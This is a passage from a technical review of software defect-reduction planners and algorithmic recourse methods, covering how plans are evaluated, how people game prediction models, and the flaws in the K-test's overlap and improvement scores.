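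A planner that has all the minimal reasons can do much better. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) gives each feature a score equal to the share of minimal reasons that contain it. In the example, each sign scores 1/3 under the first model and 1 under the second. A score of 1 means changing that feature alone to some value would change the prediction, though that value may not be achievable. The method computed exact scores within a second for logistic regression models of code changes in two projects, OpenStack and Qt. LIME's and SHAP's scores did not align with them. Exact scores are much harder to compute for many other kinds of model, so the paper also covers approximation.

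### Do people need short lists?

Supporters of short plans can reply that a busy developer will ignore a long list, however good it is. Peng and Menzies open their paper with this argument, saying that such a developer may just want to know the least they need to do to achieve the most benefit. The argument is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. In their first paper on TimeLIME, Peng and Menzies state that fewer recommendations are quicker to act on, but their experiments compare plans with past code and involve no developers.

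*Minimal Data, Maximum Clarity* (Rayegan and Menzies, 2025) cites psychologist George Miller's "magical number seven" as evidence that people have limited cognitive capacity. Miller's figure concerned how many items people can hold in immediate memory and how many levels of a stimulus, such as the pitch of a tone, they can tell apart. Developers can reread a written plan, so seven isn't an obvious limit on its length.

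Studies suggest that simple measures miss much of what people prefer. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) asked participants to choose between pairs of counterfactuals, one with the smaller total change and the other with the smaller change after weighting features by importance. A pilot study had found a notable mismatch between standard measures and people's preferences. A model of users' preferences predicted their choices with 84% accuracy, and matched them 34% better than measures such as total change. The study tested the size of changes, not their number, but counting features has the same weakness because it treats every change as equally burdensome.

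Limited attention is also a reason to make plans accurate, since a developer with time for three changes gains little from a three-item list that omits the necessary one. *Can We Trust the Actionable Guidance from Explainable AI Techniques* (Lee, 2025) examined guidance from explainers, including TimeLIME, on 32 releases of nine projects and found that the guidance failed to identify the changes needed to resolve the predicted defects.

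EZR, a recent tool from Rayegan and Menzies for tuning software settings, reduces both the data and the explanation. It picks a few informative examples and builds a small decision tree from them. Rayegan and Menzies say that with 32 examples and at least two per leaf, the tree has no more than 16 lines and refers to at most eight variables. Eight seems too low as a strict limit, because a binary tree with 16 leaves has 15 splits, each of which could use a different variable. But the trees are still small, and EZR reached at least 90% of the best known performance on 73% of 60 datasets.

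So a good optimiser can produce a very short explanation, but that does not show that the explanation helps people. Rayegan and Menzies compared EZR with LIME, SHAP and BreakDown partly by giving each method's top-ranked features to a separate optimiser. This measures how useful the features are to software, not how easily a developer can act on them. Small trees are still a promising format for plans because each branch lists conditions that belong together. A planner that cuts a long list after the third item could drop one of two changes that work only together.

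## Effectiveness: changing the prediction or changing the outcome

A plan can be practical and short and still achieve nothing. Whether it works depends on which of these results one asks for:

- *Prediction change*: the present model gives the desired prediction once the features have changed.
- *Lasting prediction change*: the desired prediction also comes from the model and threshold in use later, when the applicant returns or the team checks its next release.
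- *Real improvement*: the outcome that the model tries to predict gets better because of the plan.

Researchers call a change *gaming* if it improves a model's prediction without improving the outcome being predicted. If a lender's model has learned that people with addresses in wealthy neighbourhoods repay more often, renting a post-office box there could change the model's decision but would not help anyone repay (Friedbaum, Adiga and Tandon, 2024, *Trustworthy Actionable Perturbations*). Another example is opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026, *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*). Similarly, if a hospital uses a model to screen visitors for Covid, a visitor who takes cough drops may get in but is as infectious as before (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022, *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*).

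A real improvement doesn't always change the prediction either. Friedbaum and colleagues mention a treatment that raises a cancer patient's chance of survival from 15% to 40%. A model that predicts the more likely outcome would still predict death. Similarly, correcting a wrongly used variable removes a bug but doesn't change the file's size, coupling or complexity, so a model based on those metrics will still flag the file.

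### Do the plans change the prediction?

A change in the prediction is the easiest result to test, because it takes only a query to the model. In the study of 32 software releases mentioned under succinctness, Lee tested three planners this way: TimeLIME, SQAPlanner and one based on LIME-HPO, the tuned version of LIME. The scripts in Verssae's replication package for the study train a model on one release and use it to make predictions for the next. They then apply each planner's recommended values and check whether the prediction flips.

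Following the guidance did not guarantee that the prediction would change, and the guidance did not pinpoint the modifications needed to change it. The recommended changes also differed from those developers typically make in these projects. Lee concludes that the guidance is not yet reliable enough to justify spending limited debugging time on it.

Lee's summary describes the first finding as a failure to resolve "predicted defects", which is easy to misread. In the study's research questions, a predicted defect counts as resolved when the model no longer predicts it. Nobody edited any code or counted any bugs. The test is also strict in that it gives no credit for partial reductions in risk. If the model flags every file above 50%, a plan that cut a file's predicted risk from 90% to 55% would count as a failure.

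The failures are unsurprising, since none of these planners queries the model to check its final targets. Another difficulty is that editing the code cannot reset nine of the 37 metrics in the replication package, because those nine describe a file's history and ownership, such as how many lines developers have added to it.

Lee suggests counterfactual explanations as an alternative, and the replication package includes DiCE, a tool that generates them. Counterfactuals change the prediction by definition, but that doesn't make real improvement more likely.

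### Why a model is a poor judge of its own plans

Researchers often count a plan as successful if it lowers the model's predicted risk, using the prediction as a stand-in for the real outcome. But a planner searches through many possible changes for one that lowers the predicted risk, and this search tends to find changes for which the model's prediction is wrong.

Suppose a planner evaluates 1,000 changes, of which 50 would help, and the model classifies 95% of both the helpful and the useless changes correctly. The planner approves about 48 of the 50 helpful changes, but also about 48 of the 950 useless ones. Half of the approved changes are therefore useless, despite the model's 95% accuracy. If the useless changes also take less effort, a planner that minimises effort will mostly choose those.

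Friedbaum and colleagues note that a counterfactual search has the same mathematical form as an adversarial attack, which looks for a small alteration that makes a model misclassify its input. Both solve

$$\min_{x'} \; \text{loss}(x', \text{desired class}) + \lambda\,\text{dist}(x, x')$$

where λ sets how much weight to give to staying close to the original. They propose checking each plan with a second model, the verifier, which looks at two cases together and estimates the probability that they belong to the same class. It learns from pairs of cases in the original training data. The first model's predictions also imply a value for this probability, and a large gap between the two is a warning sign:

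$$\Delta = V(x, x') - \sum_i M_i(x)\,M_i(x')$$

Here *V* is the verifier's estimate, and *Mᵢ* is the first model's probability for class *i*. If the model gives an applicant a 10% chance of repaying before the change and 90% after it, the sum is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If the verifier estimates a 0.75 probability that both versions of the applicant belong to the same class, the gap is 0.57, and the plan probably exploits a quirk of the model.

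The verifier has a different task from the model, so the same quirk is unlikely to cause errors in both. But it is trained on data about the same people. If residents of wealthy neighbourhoods repaid more often, the verifier, like the model, will give weight to a new address. Friedbaum and colleagues treat causation as a separate problem, which one can address by allowing only changes to features believed to affect the outcome.

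### Does a second model help?

*Implementing Effective Changes in Software Projects to Optimize Runtimes and Minimize Defects* evaluated XTREE using a separate model, a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The random forest was trained on the same earlier releases as the planner. It then predicted defects in the next release before and after the recommended changes, and the best planner was the one that lowered the predictions most.

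To be used to evaluate XTREE's recommendations, a forest had to detect more than 60% of the buggy classes and raise false alarms on fewer than 40% of the clean ones. Only two of the eleven projects initially had a forest that met this standard. Rebalancing the training data and tuning the forests raised the number to five, but even these forests detected only about 60% to 65% of the buggy classes. They therefore classified more than a third of the buggy classes as clean before XTREE recommended anything. The same paper also covers plans for making software run faster, for which the forests predicted running times with 96% to 99.9% accuracy. Anyone can check those predictions by running the software and timing it.

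The paper argues that XTREE's plans move classes closer to the training data, where the judge's predictions are most trustworthy. This does reduce the risk that the forest will judge combinations of metrics absent from its training data. But the judge's accuracy was measured on classes as developers wrote them, and a class altered to match a plan may not behave like the existing classes it now resembles. The planner and the judge also share training data, so both can learn the same chance patterns. If a few classes in a branch of XTREE's tree were free of bugs by luck, the forest has learned from those classes too. The paper recommends using an outside source of truth where possible.

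A judge trained on other data would not share these accidents, but it would still learn any misleading association that holds in both datasets. König and colleagues showed how much this matters by simulating several artificial populations. They wrote the causal equations themselves, so they could work out whether a plan really helped. They then gave the altered cases to other models they had fitted to the same data, which were about as accurate as the original.

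In a simulation of job applications by programmers, these other models accepted 76% of the people who had followed ordinary counterfactuals, although none of those people had become qualified. In a simulation of Covid screening, the other models accepted everyone who had followed such counterfactuals, although nobody had the good outcome. Testing plans on a second model can reveal those that depend on one model's quirks, but not those that exploit an association every model learns.

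### Planning for real improvement

*Improvement-focused causal recourse*, the method that König and colleagues propose, replaces the condition on the prediction with a condition on the outcome:

$$\min_a \; \text{cost}(a, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(Y_{\text{after}} = 1 \mid do(a),\, x) \ge \gamma$$

*Y* = 1 is the good outcome, such as being qualified for the job. *do*(*a*) means that the person actually carries out action *a*, which also changes anything that depends on the changed features. The required confidence γ might be 95%. Only changes to causes of the outcome can raise the probability of a good outcome, so the method recommends a degree or more experience to an unqualified programmer, and never more activity on the code-sharing site GitHub.

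To calculate the probability for an individual, one needs a structural causal model, which is a set of equations stating how each variable arises from its causes and from unobserved factors. A less precise version works with averages for similar people. It needs only a diagram of which variables cause which, and the assumption that no unobserved factor affects several of them. (The section on observational data covers how to estimate such effects.)

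Improvement brings acceptance too if the lender's model scores people accurately after they have changed. Suppose that the average score of people who carry out a plan equals their real chance of a good outcome, which is γ, and that the model accepts a share η of them. Those it accepts score at most 1 and the others score at most the threshold *t*, so γ ≤ η + (1 − η)*t*. Rearranging gives

$$\eta \ge \frac{\gamma - t}{1 - t}$$

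With γ = 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, the model accepts at least 90% of them.

König and colleagues compared this method with ordinary counterfactuals in four simulations. Here are the results for three of them, with a required confidence of 95% and the version of the method that uses the full equations:

| Simulation | Type of plan | Good outcome | Accepted | Accepted by other models | Average cost |
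|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features are causes | counterfactual | 41% | 100% | 60% | 3.08 |
| All features are causes | improvement-focused | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.08 |
| Programming skill | counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| Programming skill | improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| Covid screening | counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Covid screening | improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |

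Gaming is impossible in the first simulation because every feature affects the outcome. Counterfactuals still led to a good outcome in only 41% of cases, because the model accepts anyone whose estimated chance of a good outcome is at least 50%, and the least demanding plan raises the estimate only to that threshold. A lender could reduce this problem without any causal knowledge by advising people to aim well above the threshold, but that would not prevent gaming.

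Real improvement took more effort in all three simulations, and over eight times as much for the programmers. The size of that difference comes from the researchers' choice to count one unit of experience as the same effort as 50,000 GitHub commits (saved changes to code). It is plausible that experience takes more effort than commits, since software can generate commits automatically, but the researchers did not measure the ratio.

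König and colleagues also conclude that other models are unlikely to accept people who followed plans aimed only at acceptance, but their figures don't support this, since the other models accepted most of these people in every simulation. Plans aimed at improvement were more dependable in three of the four simulations, but plans aimed only at acceptance did slightly better in the Covid simulation.

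Requiring high confidence can also rule out every plan. If no treatment could raise the cancer patient's chance of survival above 40%, a planner that requires 95% would recommend nothing. Friedbaum and colleagues handle such cases better by letting people define which results they find acceptable and then measuring how close a plan comes to those results.

### When the lender retrains its model

The other models in these simulations were not trained on data from anyone who had followed the advice. Real lenders and employers retrain their models on recent applicants, and if many of those applicants have followed the same recommendation, the recommendation can change the next model.

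König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, describe an employer whose model favours applicants with a master's degree or a busy GitHub profile. If many rejected applicants generate commits automatically, commits stop being a sign of skill. The retrained model then gives commits less weight and may reject people who followed the advice to add them. A degree is more likely to keep its predictive value, because studying for one makes people better at the job.

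They tested this in five artificial settings and in a model of first-year college grades fitted to real data. The researchers then retrained the model on data in which one third came from people who had followed the plans. In the college setting, the acceptance rate for those who had followed ordinary counterfactuals fell by nearly 80%. The rate stayed the same in every setting for those who had followed improvement-focused plans. The researchers had deliberately made gaming the easier option, so the results show how badly ordinary counterfactuals can fail, but not how often they would.

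Recommending only real causes is not always enough. In one example, half of all applicants have a degree, and 55% of those with a degree are qualified. Applicants without a degree are active on GitHub only if they are qualified, so the employer can identify and reject the unqualified ones. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub whether qualified or not, and the employer accepts them all.

The rejected applicants then get degrees, which helps some of them, but only 18% become qualified because they were the least able to begin with. Suppose they make up 20 of the next 100 cases that the employer learns from. Of the other 80 people, 40 have a degree, and 22 of those 40 are qualified. Fewer than 4 of the 20 returning applicants are qualified. That means only about 43% of the 60 people with a degree are qualified, so the retrained model rejects all of them, including those who had their degree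 from the start.

The version of improvement-focused recourse that uses the full equations would have calculated the 18% and so would not have recommended the degree to these applicants. The version based on averages could have recommended it, because it would have used the 55% figure for people with degrees in general.

Avasarala and colleagues change the model instead of the advice. They look for a *stable* model, meaning one that comes out the same when the lender retrains it on people who have responded to it. Their model is a weighted sum of the features, and each person makes the change that raises their score most after subtracting its cost:

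$$a^* = \frac{\kappa}{2}\, C^{-1} G_x\, w$$

Here, *w* contains the model's weights, *C* contains the costs, *Gₓ* describes how a change in one feature affects the others, and κ is larger when people can change more easily. On simulated loan data, repeated retraining settled quickly when κ was small but never settled when κ was 5, 10 or 15. On data from 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, it settled at every value tested. The stable models had smaller prediction errors than models that ignored people's responses, and the advantage grew with κ.

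These results are weak evidence about gaming in practice. The formula for *a*\* doesn't contain the person's own features, so everyone makes the same change and their ranking stays the same. A model could correct for this uniform shift by adjusting a constant term, but the one used here has none, and its absence may explain part of the improvement. The outcomes in the Taiwan experiment are probabilities from another model, not records of what happened after clients changed their behaviour. Smaller prediction errors mean that the lender can better predict who will repay, but they don't show that more people will.

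### When places are limited

A plan can also stop working even if the model stays the same. If a lender has enough money for 40 loans and receives 100 applications, it accepts the 40 applicants with the highest scores, so the threshold depends on who else applies.

*Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four candidates for two places. The threshold is 0.51, and both rejected candidates raise their scores to about that level. In the next round, two new candidates replace the two winners, and one of them has a higher score, which leaves only one place for the two people who followed the advice.

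Ceccon and colleagues measure *recourse reliability*, the share of people accepted among those who carried out their plan and reapplied. Because an adviser could raise this figure by setting targets that almost nobody reaches, they also measure how many of the people who received advice carry it out and reapply. Their method learns by trial and error in a simulation to set a target score that should remain sufficient for a fixed number of rounds, after which the advice expires.

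Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, studies a harsher case in which the previous winners compete again. Advice to reach the old threshold is then almost useless, because all the winners already score at least that much. In experiments on four real and two artificial datasets, people spent effort following this advice, but it barely increased the share of previously rejected applicants who got in. Jabbari assumes that higher scores reflect better qualifications, so in this setting people can become better qualified and still be rejected.

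Higher targets work better, but they require larger changes. With data on Californian incomes, an algorithm that set a separate target for each person got 9.6% of the rejected applicants accepted when they could make only small changes, and 51.4% when they could make changes six times as large. Setting a single target for everyone got a similar share accepted as the larger changes did, with changes that were on average little more than half the size.

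The lender in this experiment accepts 40% of applicants, so each of these successes takes a place from someone else. If 51.4% of the other 60% get in, they take about 31 of every 40 places, and roughly three quarters of the applicants originally accepted lose theirs. Real borrowers who already have a loan usually don't apply again in the next round, so the set-up of Ceccon and colleagues is probably closer to ordinary lending. But both set-ups show that advice that works for one applicant may fail if the lender gives it to everybody.

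### When the applicant only wants to be accepted

An applicant may reasonably want a loan without wanting to improve themselves. In the simulation of programmers, the improvement-focused plans took over eight times as much effort as the counterfactuals, and the original model accepted slightly fewer of the people who followed them. If the employer has promised to accept anyone who follows its advice, the applicant has little reason to choose the harder plan. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup agree that employers should keep such promises, but point out that employers would then have to accept people they know are unqualified. They also concede that gaming may be justified when a model is used for a morally questionable purpose.

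Some refused applicants would have repaid their loans, like some of the older borrowers in the invented dataset of Cheon and colleagues. If such an applicant gets approved through a trick, the trick corrects the model's mistake and the lender gains a good customer. But neither the lender nor the applicants can be sure in advance which refused applicants would repay.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, object more generally to explanations that focus on what the applicant should change. They imagine a bank that rejects a 65-year-old applicant mainly because of age. The bank could tell the applicant to reduce their debts by $50,000 and earn $20,000 more a year. That advice might work, but it hides the main reason for the rejection and makes the problem the applicant's responsibility. An applicant who knew the main reason might challenge the decision instead. The same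 objection applies to improvement-focused advice, which is also based on the assumption that the applicant, not the model, needs to change. König and colleagues recommend giving people who want to contest a decision additional explanations of how the model actually reached it.

A plan that only changes the prediction can be sensible for a loan applicant who can afford the repayments and will reapply before the lender retrains its model. Software teams have no similar reason to accept a change in the prediction alone, because testers who trust a wrong "clean" label will look for bugs elsewhere.

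## Judging plans against what people did anyway

Open-source projects keep public records of code changes and reported bugs. Krishna and Menzies proposed using these records to judge plans nobody has carried out. Their K-test finds files that developers changed in the way a plan recommends, without having seen the plan, and checks whether those files had fewer bugs afterward.

Krishna and Menzies had reasons for not checking plans more directly. Rerunning a project's own tests would reveal little, because people reported these bugs after the release, so the existing tests may have missed them. Some researchers score the changed code with a separate quality model, but a model learned from other projects may do badly on a new one. Peng and Menzies also distrust developers' opinions of plans. They cite a study of ten common beliefs about bugs, in which one that 76% of developers held ranked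 only seventh for support in project data.

### The procedure

The test needs three consecutive releases, *x*, *y* and *z*. For the text editor jEdit, Peng and Menzies used versions 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2.

1. Train the planner on release *x*. TimeLIME also compares *x* with *y* to find the metrics that developers change most.
2. Produce a plan for every file that had reported bugs in *y* and exists in all three releases.
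3. Measure the same files in *z*. The *overlap score* is the share of metrics whose value in *z* agrees with the plan.
4. Count the bugs that each file lost or gained between *y* and *z*, and combine these counts with the overlaps into an *improvement score*.

Peng and Menzies illustrate the overlap score with four metrics on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Metric | Release *y* | Plan | Release *z* | Agrees? |
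|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average method size | 0.2 | no change | 0.2 | yes |
| Lines of code | 0.1 | 0–0.1 | 0.3 | no |
| LCOM | 0.9 | 0–0.9 | 0.3 | yes |
| Coupled classes (CBO) | 0.5 | no change | 0.2 | no |

Two of the four metrics agree, so the overlap is 50%. A metric that the plan leaves alone counts as agreement if the developers left it alone too. For file *i* and *M* metrics, the score is

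$$s_i = \frac{\text{number of metrics whose value in } z \text{ agrees with the plan}}{M}$$

Let *nᵢ* be the number of bugs the file lost between *y* and *z*, which is negative if it gained bugs. The improvement score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i s_i\, n_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

The numerator increases with bugs lost and decreases with bugs gained, both in proportion to the overlap. Peng and Menzies divide by the total so that a planner doesn't get a higher score just because a project had more bugs to lose.

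### TimeLIME's results

These are the nine trials mentioned in the comparison of plan lengths. Camel appears twice because it had four suitable releases. The overlaps are medians over the files in each trial.

| Trial | Bugs in *y* → *z* | Overlap, TimeLIME | Overlap, plain LIME | Improvement, TimeLIME | Improvement, plain LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jEdit | 216 → 74 | 90% | 35% | 86% | 43% |
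| Camel, first trial | 508 → 247 | 95% | 85% | 84% | 77% |
| Camel, second trial | 334 → 316 | 95% | 40% | 65% | 63% |
| Log4j | 83 → 120 | 75% | 35% | 78% | 43% |
| Xalan | 529 → 381 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 85% |
| Ant | 183 → 163 | 85% | 70% | 94% | 99% |
| Velocity | 321 → 144 | 100% | 50% | 91% | 48% |
| POI | 495 → 366 | 75% | 45% | 75% | 43% |
| Synapse | 97 → 65 | 75% | 73% | 71% | 60% |

TimeLIME had the highest overlap of all the planners in every trial, and the highest improvement score in every trial except Ant. Replacing its black-box model with a different type made little difference to the overlaps.

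TimeLIME and plain LIME were about equal on precision and recall. Developers later made 74% of the changes TimeLIME recommended and 69% of those plain LIME recommended (precision). TimeLIME had recommended 59% of the changes developers later made, and plain LIME 61% (recall). A statistical test put the two planners in the same group on both measures. XTREE came next on both, with a recall of 25%.

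### CounterACT's action rules

CounterACT, the planner that *Mining Action Rules for Defect Reduction Planning* introduced, doesn't need a black-box model. It starts by collecting rules that describe existing classes, such as these two:

- average complexity above 1.4 and more than 14 coupled classes → buggy
- average complexity above 1.4 and at most 14 coupled classes → clean

The conditions differ only in coupling, so CounterACT joins them into an *action rule*: if a class has an average complexity above 1.4 and more than 14 coupled classes, reduce the coupling to 14 or less. CounterACT can recommend changes only to the ten metrics that changed most between earlier releases.

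An action rule's confidence is the product of the confidences of the two rules it came from. Here the first rule has a confidence of 91% and the action rule has 52%, so the second rule must have about 57%. The 52% is the chance that, if one class is picked at random from each group, the highly coupled one is buggy and the other is clean. The paper reports an average confidence of 89% for CounterACT's rules and interprets it as the chance that a class will be clean after the recommended change. That doesn't follow, because the two groups contain different classes and the calculation doesn't involve any class moving between them.

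Several action rules often apply to the same file. CounterACT compares the resulting plans with past cases that ended without bugs, and returns the plan with the highest median overlap. This is an improvement on TimeLIME, which counts every past change as a precedent whether or not it helped. But CounterACT therefore chooses plans by nearly the same measure that the K-test uses to score them. It doesn't use release *z* to choose, so no test data leaks into the choice, but it should still score high whenever developers keep making the same kinds of changes.

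On the same nine trials, CounterACT's median overlap was typically 95%, compared with an average of 79% for TimeLIME. Its plans also had a precision of 82% and a recall of 95.5%. These are the average improvement scores in the two studies:

| Planner | TimeLIME study | CounterACT study |
|---|---|---|
| CounterACT | – | 91% |
| TimeLIME | 82% | 77% |
| Plain LIME | 62% | 71% |
| XTREE | 51% | 69% |
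| Oliveira | 51% | 52% |
| Alves | 46% | 45% |
| Random changes | 42% | 22% |
| Shatnawi | 19% | 52% |

Both studies list the same releases, files and bug counts, so the differences between the columns must come from how the researchers implemented and configured the planners. For example, in the CounterACT study, the other planners could change as many metrics as CounterACT, while TimeLIME's own limit is five. Some of these differences are larger than the gaps between planners that the researchers treat as important.

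The overlap scores also vary between studies. Krishna and Menzies found that, in most files, XTREE's plans overlapped by more than 75% with what developers did, while the plans of Alves, Shatnawi and Oliveira mostly overlapped by less than 25%. In the trials by Peng and Menzies, all four planners had similar overlaps, averaging about 50%.

### From releases to single commits

The CounterACT study also compared plans with much smaller changes, using *commits* (the individual sets of changes that developers save) from five Apache projects, including Kafka and ZooKeeper. For each buggy commit to a file, the researchers found a later commit to the same file that was not labelled buggy and treated it as the fix.

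The paper reports that TimeLIME's average overlap fell from 79% between releases to 38% between commits, while CounterACT still reached 86%. But the paper's figures for the five projects average 35% for TimeLIME and 84% for CounterACT. Plain LIME also averages 35%, so restricting plans to frequently changed metrics gave no advantage here.

The fall may result more from the set-up than from TimeLIME. The supposed fix is any later commit without a bug label, so it may be unrelated to the bug. The researchers also let planners change ten of the 18 metrics. If a small commit changes none of the metrics, a plan that changes ten matches it on only eight, an overlap of 44%.

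The overlap scores for TimeLIME and CounterACT may also not be comparable. With 18 metrics, every median overlap should be a multiple of 1/36, but none of the medians for either planner is. TimeLIME's five medians are all multiples of 1/11, such as 36.36% and 45.45%, while none of CounterACT's are. This suggests that the researchers counted the overlap over different sets of metrics for the two planners.

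### The argument behind the scores

To get from these scores to the advice that developers should use TimeLIME, one needs an argument like this:

1. The overlap score shows how closely developers did what the plan recommends.
2. The improvement score shows whether the files that changed in this way lost more bugs than the others.
3. If they did, developers who follow such plans in future can expect to lose more bugs too.
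4. TimeLIME has the highest improvement score.
5. So developers should follow TimeLIME's plans.

Premise 3 can fail because of confounding, which the next section covers. Premises 1 and 2 are easier to check, since they are about formulas. The examples below are invented for this report, but they follow from the formulas above.

### Credit for leaving metrics alone

Suppose developers change 4 of a file's 20 metrics. A plan to change nothing matches what they did on the other 16, so its overlap score is 80%. A plan that correctly recommends two of the four changes, and adds two that nobody made, also scores 80%. The overlap score therefore doesn't distinguish partly correct advice from no advice.

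This also happens in the real data. In Xalan, Shatnawi's plans had a median overlap of 90%, although developers made only 1% of the recommended changes. Over all nine trials, Shatnawi's overlap averaged 53%, the same as XTREE's, but developers made over a third of XTREE's recommended changes and almost none of Shatnawi's. Neither the TimeLIME study nor the CounterACT study reports the score of an empty plan, which would be the obvious baseline.

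It probably explains most of TimeLIME's lead over plain LIME, too. The two planners were about equally good at recommending changes that later occurred, but TimeLIME's overlap averaged 88% and plain LIME's 58%. The main remaining difference is that TimeLIME leaves more metrics alone, and developers usually leave most of them alone.

A plan can even get credit for a recommended change that nobody made. In the four-metric example, the target for LCOM is 0 to 0.9, and the file's value is already 0.9. The target for lines of code also includes the current value. If the developers had left the file unchanged, the plan would have scored 100%. In their first paper on TimeLIME, Peng and Menzies give a similar example in which average method size stays at 0.2, and they count this as matching a target of 0.1 to 0.3.

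If the precision figures count such cases as changes, that would explain an inconsistency in the results. An overlap of 88% means that TimeLIME's plans disagreed with the later release on about 2.4 of the 20 metrics. Given its precision and recall, TimeLIME must have been right about a similar number of changes, so developers changed at most about five metrics per file. The same calculation for plain LIME implies that it was right about nearly eight changes per file. Both planners worked on the same files, so this is possible only if some of those eight "changes" were metrics that stayed where they were. (The calculation uses averages of medians, so it is rough, but the gap is large.)

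The overlap formula that Peng and Menzies print would avoid much of the problem if they applied it only to changes. It is the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. In the four-metric example, three metrics change in the plan, in the developers' work or in both, and the two match on one of those changes, so the index would be 1/3. An empty plan would score 0 for any file that developers changed.

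### How little the improvement score depends on bugs

If a planner's plans have the same overlap *c* with every file, the improvement score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i c\, n_i}{\sum_i n_i} = c$$

whatever happened to the bugs. In the extreme case, a planner that perfectly predicts what the developers will do has an overlap of 100% with every file. Its improvement score is then also 100%, even if the project ends up with twice as many bugs. Such a planner would be useless, since it only recommends what developers are about to do anyway.

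More generally, the score has two parts:

$$S = \bar{s} + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s, n)}{\bar{n}}$$

Here *s̄* is the average overlap and *n̄* is the average number of bugs lost per file. The covariance, the second part, is positive if files with a higher overlap tended to lose more bugs. Only the covariance gives any evidence that the plans are associated with fewer bugs, but a planner can get a high score from the first part alone.

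For example, take two files, one of which lost ten bugs while the other lost none:

| | Overlap with the file that lost 10 bugs | Overlap with the file that lost none | Improvement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Planner B | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Planner B's plans resemble the change that coincided with fewer bugs and differ from the one that didn't. Planner A gets the higher score, even though its plans resemble both changes equally and so provide no evidence about which changes help.

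*Mining Action Rules for Defect Reduction Planning* wrongly calls the improvement score a correlation between overlap and better quality. Adding the same amount to every overlap raises this score but would leave a correlation unchanged.

The published results don't give the average overlaps, so one can only estimate the second part by using medians instead. In the TimeLIME study, the averages over the nine trials are:

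| Planner | Median overlap | Improvement score |
|---|---|---|
| TimeLIME | 88% | 82% |
| Plain LIME | 58% | 62% |
| Oliveira | 53% | 51% |
| XTREE | 53% | 51% |
| Alves | 48% | 46% |
| Random changes | 45% | 42% |
| Shatnawi | 53% | 19% |

For every planner except Shatnawi's, the improvement score is within six points of the overlap. So the ranking mostly reflects how well each planner's output agreed with the later release, and there is no clear sign that files closer to TimeLIME's plans lost more bugs. Shatnawi's score may be low because a plan that recommends very little agrees best with files that developers hardly touched, and those files are unlikely to lose bugs.

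The second part can also become very large when the total number of bugs hardly changes, because the formula then divides by a small number. In Camel's second trial, the files lost only 18 bugs overall. Suppose 118 bugs disappeared from some files and 100 appeared in others. If the overlap is 70% everywhere, the score is 70%. If the overlap is 75% where bugs disappeared and 65% where they appeared, the score is 131%. If those two overlaps are swapped, the score is 9%.

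This may explain why Camel was the only project on which TimeLIME did not perform best in the first paper by Peng and Menzies, which used the same three Camel releases as this trial. They suspected that inexperienced new staff had introduced bugs, but an unstable score seems at least as likely.

### When the number of bugs rises

The formula goes wrong if a project gains bugs overall, because the denominator is then negative. Suppose one file gained three bugs and had an overlap of 0.9 with its plan, while another lost one bug and had an overlap of 0.1. The score is

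$$\frac{0.9 \times (-3) + 0.1 \times 1}{-3 + 1} = \frac{-2.6}{-2} = 130\%$$

The plans closely resemble the harmful change and hardly resemble the helpful one, yet the score is better than perfect.

Log4j is a real case. The files in that trial gained 37 bugs overall, and TimeLIME received an improvement score of 78%, the highest of any planner. Peng and Menzies intended the numerator to penalise plans that resemble bug-adding changes. Multiplying the scores by the total of −37 recovers the numerators, which are about −29 for TimeLIME, −16 for plain LIME and −9 for Shatnawi. Before the division, TimeLIME therefore had the worst result of all the planners, and Shatnawi had the best. Dividing by a negative number reversed the order. (This assumes that the software follows the published formula. If it treats negative totals differently, the paper doesn't mention it.)

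The problem isn't limited to Log4j, because reversing the sign of every bug change leaves the score the same: the minus signs cancel. A planner would get the same score on a project where every file lost bugs as on one where every file gained the same number. The CounterACT study subtracts the bug counts in the opposite order from Peng and Menzies, which doesn't affect its results. The study reports a score of 87% for CounterACT on Log4j and cites the scores as evidence that quality tends to improve when overlap is high.

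### Which files the test follows

Every file in the test had at least one reported bug in release *y*. Bug counts vary partly by chance, so files chosen because they had bugs will tend to have fewer in the next release, whatever the developers do. The total bug count fell in eight of the nine trials, which would be unsurprising even if no change had helped.

The test also follows files by name. If developers move the buggy half of a class into a new file, bugs people later report there don't count, and the old file appears to have improved. The test may therefore favour plans that lead developers to split classes, even if the bugs only move to another file.

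### The researchers' replies

All three groups of researchers acknowledge the test's limits. Krishna and Menzies discuss the fallacy of assuming that whatever follows an event was caused by it, and state that their results don't show what causes bugs to disappear. Peng and Menzies call the K-test "a statement of historical observation". Plans that are better in their sense have some likelihood, but no certainty, of helping in future. *Mining Action Rules for Defect Reduction Planning* states that its results do not prove that CounterACT fixed more bugs, and that claiming this would require telling developers to follow the plans.

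These replies are not enough, because the scores don't establish an association between following a plan and losing bugs. The improvement score can be high when there is no association, and even when following a plan is associated with losing fewer bugs. Peng and Menzies also go further than their caveat allows when they conclude that TimeLIME's plans are better at reducing defects.

Peng and Menzies's other reply concerns changes that weren't in the plan. If developers made many of these, they might explain any drop in bugs. Peng and Menzies argue that high precision and recall make this less likely. The check is sensible, but a recall of 59% means that many later changes were not in the plans. Plain LIME did equally well on both measures, so neither is a reason to prefer TimeLIME.

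They also measure only agreement with developers. Peng and Menzies write that, ideally, the defect-reducing plans should have high precision and recall. But they report one figure per project, without separating the files that lost bugs from those that gained them. A planner could get the same figures by predicting what developers usually do, such as adding code in every release.

### What the test can still show

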